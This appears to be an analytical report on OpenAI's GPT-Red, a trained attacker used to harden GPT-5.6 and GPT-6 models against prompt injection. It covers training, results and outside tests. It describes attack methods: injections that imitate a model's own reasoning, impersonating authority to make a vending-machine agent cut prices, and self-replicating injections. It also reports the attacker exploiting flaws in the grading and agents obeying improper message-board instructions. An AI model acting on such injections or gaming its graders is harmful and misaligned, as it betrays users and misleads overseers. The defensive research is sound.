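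The validity checks are necessary because the attacker will exploit flaws in the training setup if it can. A real attacker might control part of a web page, but not how the defender's search tool works, so training against a rewritten search tool would be useless. The attacker can also exploit errors in the judges. In one direct-injection task, the developer's rules banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker's prompt requested a reply in Chinese, and the program checking the rule counted that reply as a violation. OpenAI describes such exploits as common among its attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model that GPT-Red helped to train, mentions later changes to the grading that remove ambiguities and make it harder to exploit.

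### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI built most of the training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models general skills. These include web browsing, reading email and calendars, calling other software and writing code. When the defender is about to read outside content, such as a search result, the system pauses it and lets GPT-Red edit a marked part of that content. In some tasks GPT-Red attacks with a picture, such as a doctored receipt. If the picture replaces one the defender needs, it must still contain the facts needed to complete the user's task.

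GPT-Red's attacks can arrive in the middle of a long task, after the defender has made a plan, run searches and edited files. The defender resumes from the point of attack, much as Go-Exploit starts games from saved positions. Most of the academic experiments left out these mid-task states. Self-RedTeam's defender, for example, trained only on opening messages.

GPT-Red searches for attacks only within the situation it is given, where the task and the place for the attack are already set. The designers' mix of tasks determines how often each kind of situation appears, so GPT-Red can't spend all its time on email just because email is easy to attack. But the defender gets no practice on tasks missing from the mix, and the rules also exclude some attacks. OpenAI assumes that an attacker can alter a single tool response or a few unprotected files, so an attack that needs several coordinated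 messages from different sources may never come up.

### Trained attackers against frozen ones

OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker to find out whether the attacker needs to learn. The first was a frozen language model instructed to attack. The second was also frozen but could test its drafts on the defender and revise them. The third learned alongside the defender. Defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct injections held out from training.

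This comparison is more informative than AdvGame's because the second attacker, though frozen, adapts to the defender by revising its drafts. In AdvGame, a frozen attacker that never saw the defender's responses had produced most of the improvement. An attacker that only revises its drafts still starts each attack with the same tendencies, and the attacker that learned gave better results. However, OpenAI shows the difference only in a plot, and the experiment used direct injections and one of OpenAI's smaller models as the defender.

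Later versions of the learning attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker didn't fall into the cycles that are possible in theory. Attackers that trained while the defender stayed fixed did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on one style of attack. This agrees with Tava's single run against a frozen defender, in which the attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner.

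### One defender or many

In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Adding more defenders reduced this problem, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack.

Suppose there are three defenders, and each falls for a different style of attack 60 percent of the time and for each of the other two styles 5 percent of the time. An attacker that faces only the first defender can always use the same style and succeed 60 percent of the time. If it faces all three equally often, a single style succeeds only (60 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 23 percent, of the time. An attacker that first works out which defender it is facing and then picks the matching style still succeeds 60 percent of the time. Training against a group therefore rewards the attacker for keeping all three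 styles and for probing before it attacks.

OpenAI tested this with nine frozen defenders. After training an attacker against all of them, the researchers took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had tailored its attacks to individual defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues had hoped for this when they suggested a pool of defenders as a remedy for narrowing.

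However, an attacker that used just one attack against each defender would pass this test, and nine attacks might still be a narrow set. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's attacks as diverse based on reading them, and doesn't give a measurement like Tava's retention. It also compares the attackers produced by single-defender and multi-defender training, not the defenders that would result from training on their attacks. The evidence that training against many defenders keeps an attacker's attacks varied is therefore stronger than the evidence that this variety makes the next model safer.

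### How GPT-5.6 used the attacks

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Nobody had published a larger safety training run. OpenAI doesn't let anyone outside the company use GPT-Red.

After this training ended, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-Red had learned against changing defenders, but it did not keep learning as GPT-5.6 improved. This setup is closer to training against a frozen attacker and has the same risk of overfitting.

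OpenAI also ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. Hard-example mining, by contrast, trains on the strongest attacks first. Holding out the stronger attacks makes the test more demanding, since the defender has to generalize from weaker ones, but it may also have made GPT-5.6 less robust.

The company also held out one dataset in each area, such as web search, and programming agents entirely. The table gives the main results and the source of the attacks in each test.

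| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attacks adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-Red | No | Resisted more than 50% in every group, and up to 89% |
| Repeat of a 2025 injection challenge | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from that challenge | People | No | Resisted all of them |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An earlier learned attacker | No | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

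In the worst group in the first row, close to half of the attacks may have succeeded. These attacks had worked before, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows that many of GPT-Red's stronger attacks still worked after training on the weaker ones.

The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. People wrote those attacks in 2025, long before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. KataGo's defenders also did very well against old attacks before losing to new ones. Tests that use recorded attacks are also easy to saturate. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 65 percent of known attacks through connected services such as email, GPT-5.2 resisted 97 percent, and GPT-5.5 resisted 100 percent. OpenAI has since dropped that test.

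The last row covers a family of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. The attacker's text imitates the defender's private reasoning, so the defender may act on it as if it were its own. GPT-5.6 still fails on 4.1 percent of these recorded attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions, fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, a rate about 80 times lower. The two figures are averages over different sets of attacks, because the recorded attacks came from a run that specialized in this family. But they show that a low average failure rate against the newest attacker can greatly understate the risk from one kind of attack.

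It is hard to say how much of GPT-5.6's improvement came from GPT-Red, because OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with older models that differ in many other ways, not with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Some of the older models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. The jump from 5.2 percent to 95.9 percent is probably due largely to learned attackers, because it is so large and so specific to the attacks they supplied. Smaller gains elsewhere are harder to attribute.

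OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and loss of general ability, and reports that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

### Earlier work on Atlas and Gemini

GPT-Red grew out of narrower projects. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection* (December 2025) described an attacker for a single product, a web browser with a built-in agent. Aiming to find new exploits before real attackers did, OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to find injections that worked on the agent, then strengthened the agent against them and searched again. GPT-Red applies a similar idea to many kinds of task at once, and one of its training environments now covers attacks on browser agents through what they see on the screen.

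Google described its own experience in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues. OpenAI groups this work with earlier methods that either instruct an existing model to attack or train an attacker on narrow goals in a few environments. By OpenAI's account, the two companies' methods differ mainly in breadth. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both the Gemini paper and GPT-Red.

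An attacker trained on a wider range of goals should find more kinds of vulnerabilities. One trained only to steal private information, for example, is not rewarded for finding ways to make the same agent delete files. But neither company has isolated the effect of breadth by training one defender against a broad attacker and another against a narrow one with the same amount of computing.

### How GPT-Red compares with human attackers

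*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge in the table, a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Most of the lead authors work at Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and others come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The competition was therefore external to any one laboratory, but not independent of the laboratories as a group.

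OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios internally and set GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human attackers. It had not trained on these scenarios or goals, so its skills transferred to new ones.

Part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from being able to test attacks before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit its first attempt, and much better when it could try attacks on the defender first. GPT-Red did better still, and its margin over GPT-5.5 with the same tools is the best measure of what attack training added. In another experiment, both models tried to steal data from a programming agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red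 kept finding attacks.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. GPT-Red impersonated someone with authority and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, offer a new item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

People are still needed because, as OpenAI notes, they may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would never produce. The competition fixed its scenarios in advance, which suits a learned attacker because it only has to search within them.

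### What a low failure rate means for a persistent attacker

In August 2026, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red to the system card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, the smallest version. Luna had been the weakest of the three on an older set of recorded attacks through search and other tools. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the attacker, although the differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

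These rates are successes divided by all of GPT-Red's attempts. A real attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0377)¹⁵ ≈ 44 percent,

and in 50 attempts it would be 85 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes the same point about hundreds or thousands of attempts. The true figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster. If all of them came from 4 percent of scenarios, where nearly every attempt worked, an attacker in any other scenario could try forever and get nowhere. An average cannot distinguish these two cases, but they call for different training data. Clustered failures call for practice on a few scenarios, and scattered ones for practice on many.

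GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company continued training against GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the same kind of test, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99 percent of direct ones. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol matches Astra on direct injections but resists only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. Sol's failure rate on indirect injections is about 14 times Astra's.

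### A test with someone else's attacks

The Astra report also includes an outside comparison by Gray Swan, which tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks covered programming, tool use and control of a computer. Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The middle row of the table shows OpenAI's own results converted to the same form, assuming that attempts are independent.

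| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% |
| OpenAI's test, at least one success in 15 | 44% | 3% | 93% |
| Gray Swan's test, at least one success in 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |

Astra did better than its predecessor on both tests, so it did not become more robust only by memorizing GPT-Red's usual attacks. But the improvement was much larger against the attacker that had supplied its training data. The level of risk also differed between the tests. An attacker that succeeds at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5 percent of scenarios has an average success rate of at least 0.57 percent per attempt (8.5/15), nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's test.

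Some of the defender's learning may have been specific to GPT-Red, which would explain this pattern, but there could be other causes. Gray Swan selected its attacks, so they were probably stronger than GPT-Red's average attempt. However, Gray Swan's test should have been easier for Astra in two other ways. Its attacks were recorded, whereas GPT-Red could respond to the model it was attacking, and it tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement transfers, but 69 percent is a better guess than 94 percent for attacks that OpenAI's own attacker did not write.

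Other outside evidence suggests treating the laboratory's figures as a lower bound on risk. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that stronger attacks that adapt to the defence get past published protections against jailbreaks and prompt injections. OpenAI cites the paper as a reason to train against a learning attacker instead of a fixed collection of attacks. The same reasoning supports testing the finished defender with a new attacker trained against it, as researchers did with KataGo. GPT-Red can revise its drafts for each new model, but OpenAI has not described running such a test.

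Developers also differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat compared three of them in early 2026 and found that only one had disclosed how attack success rates rise from one attempt to 200. Without that data, outsiders have to guess whether failures are clustered or scattered.

### Weaknesses outside the attacker's training

OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training in three areas: attacks that use images, attacks that unfold over several messages, and jailbreaks that try to get harmful content out of the model. The results for GPT-5.6 fit this list. Its resistance to injections, on which GPT-Red had trained most, improved greatly, while its resistance to jailbreaks over several messages was about the same as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI calls that jailbreak test provisional, and its scoring is much stricter, since one unsafe answer in a whole series of attempts counts as a failure.

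Long conversations had been a weak point before. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, an outside testing company, tested GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent when the attacker could use several messages. Testing that model only with single messages would have missed most of the problem.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed its training to cover jailbreaks better, then tested the model with attackers that had contributed nothing to the training data. One such attacker supplied half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests. Another test used attackers that adapt over several messages and that OpenAI describes as quite different from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both. These results are stronger evidence of general robustness than any test with GPT-Red, although all of these attackers came from inside OpenAI and may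 miss the same weaknesses that the company does.

The gain did not last, which shows that robustness does not automatically carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and admitted in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. The company responded by adjusting when the two new models refuse high-risk requests.

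Another test in the Astra report shows that a model can resist GPT-Red's attacks and still often follow improper instructions from another source. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the improper instructions 52 percent of the time, although GPT-Red's indirect injections had succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of attempts. Astra engaged in 27 percent of runs and never followed the instructions.

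OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 percent does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 would misbehave in use. But the instructions came from an untrusted source, as in any indirect injection. The main difference was that the agent had gone looking for other agents' messages, instead of coming across an altered document while doing its task. A defender can evidently learn to distrust instructions in one setting and still obey them in another.

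New settings can also reveal attacks that nobody had planned for. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves. In simulations, an agent that read one of these injections wrote it into its own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist them. An environment that stops after one agent's task would not have shown this spread between agents, however good the attacker was.
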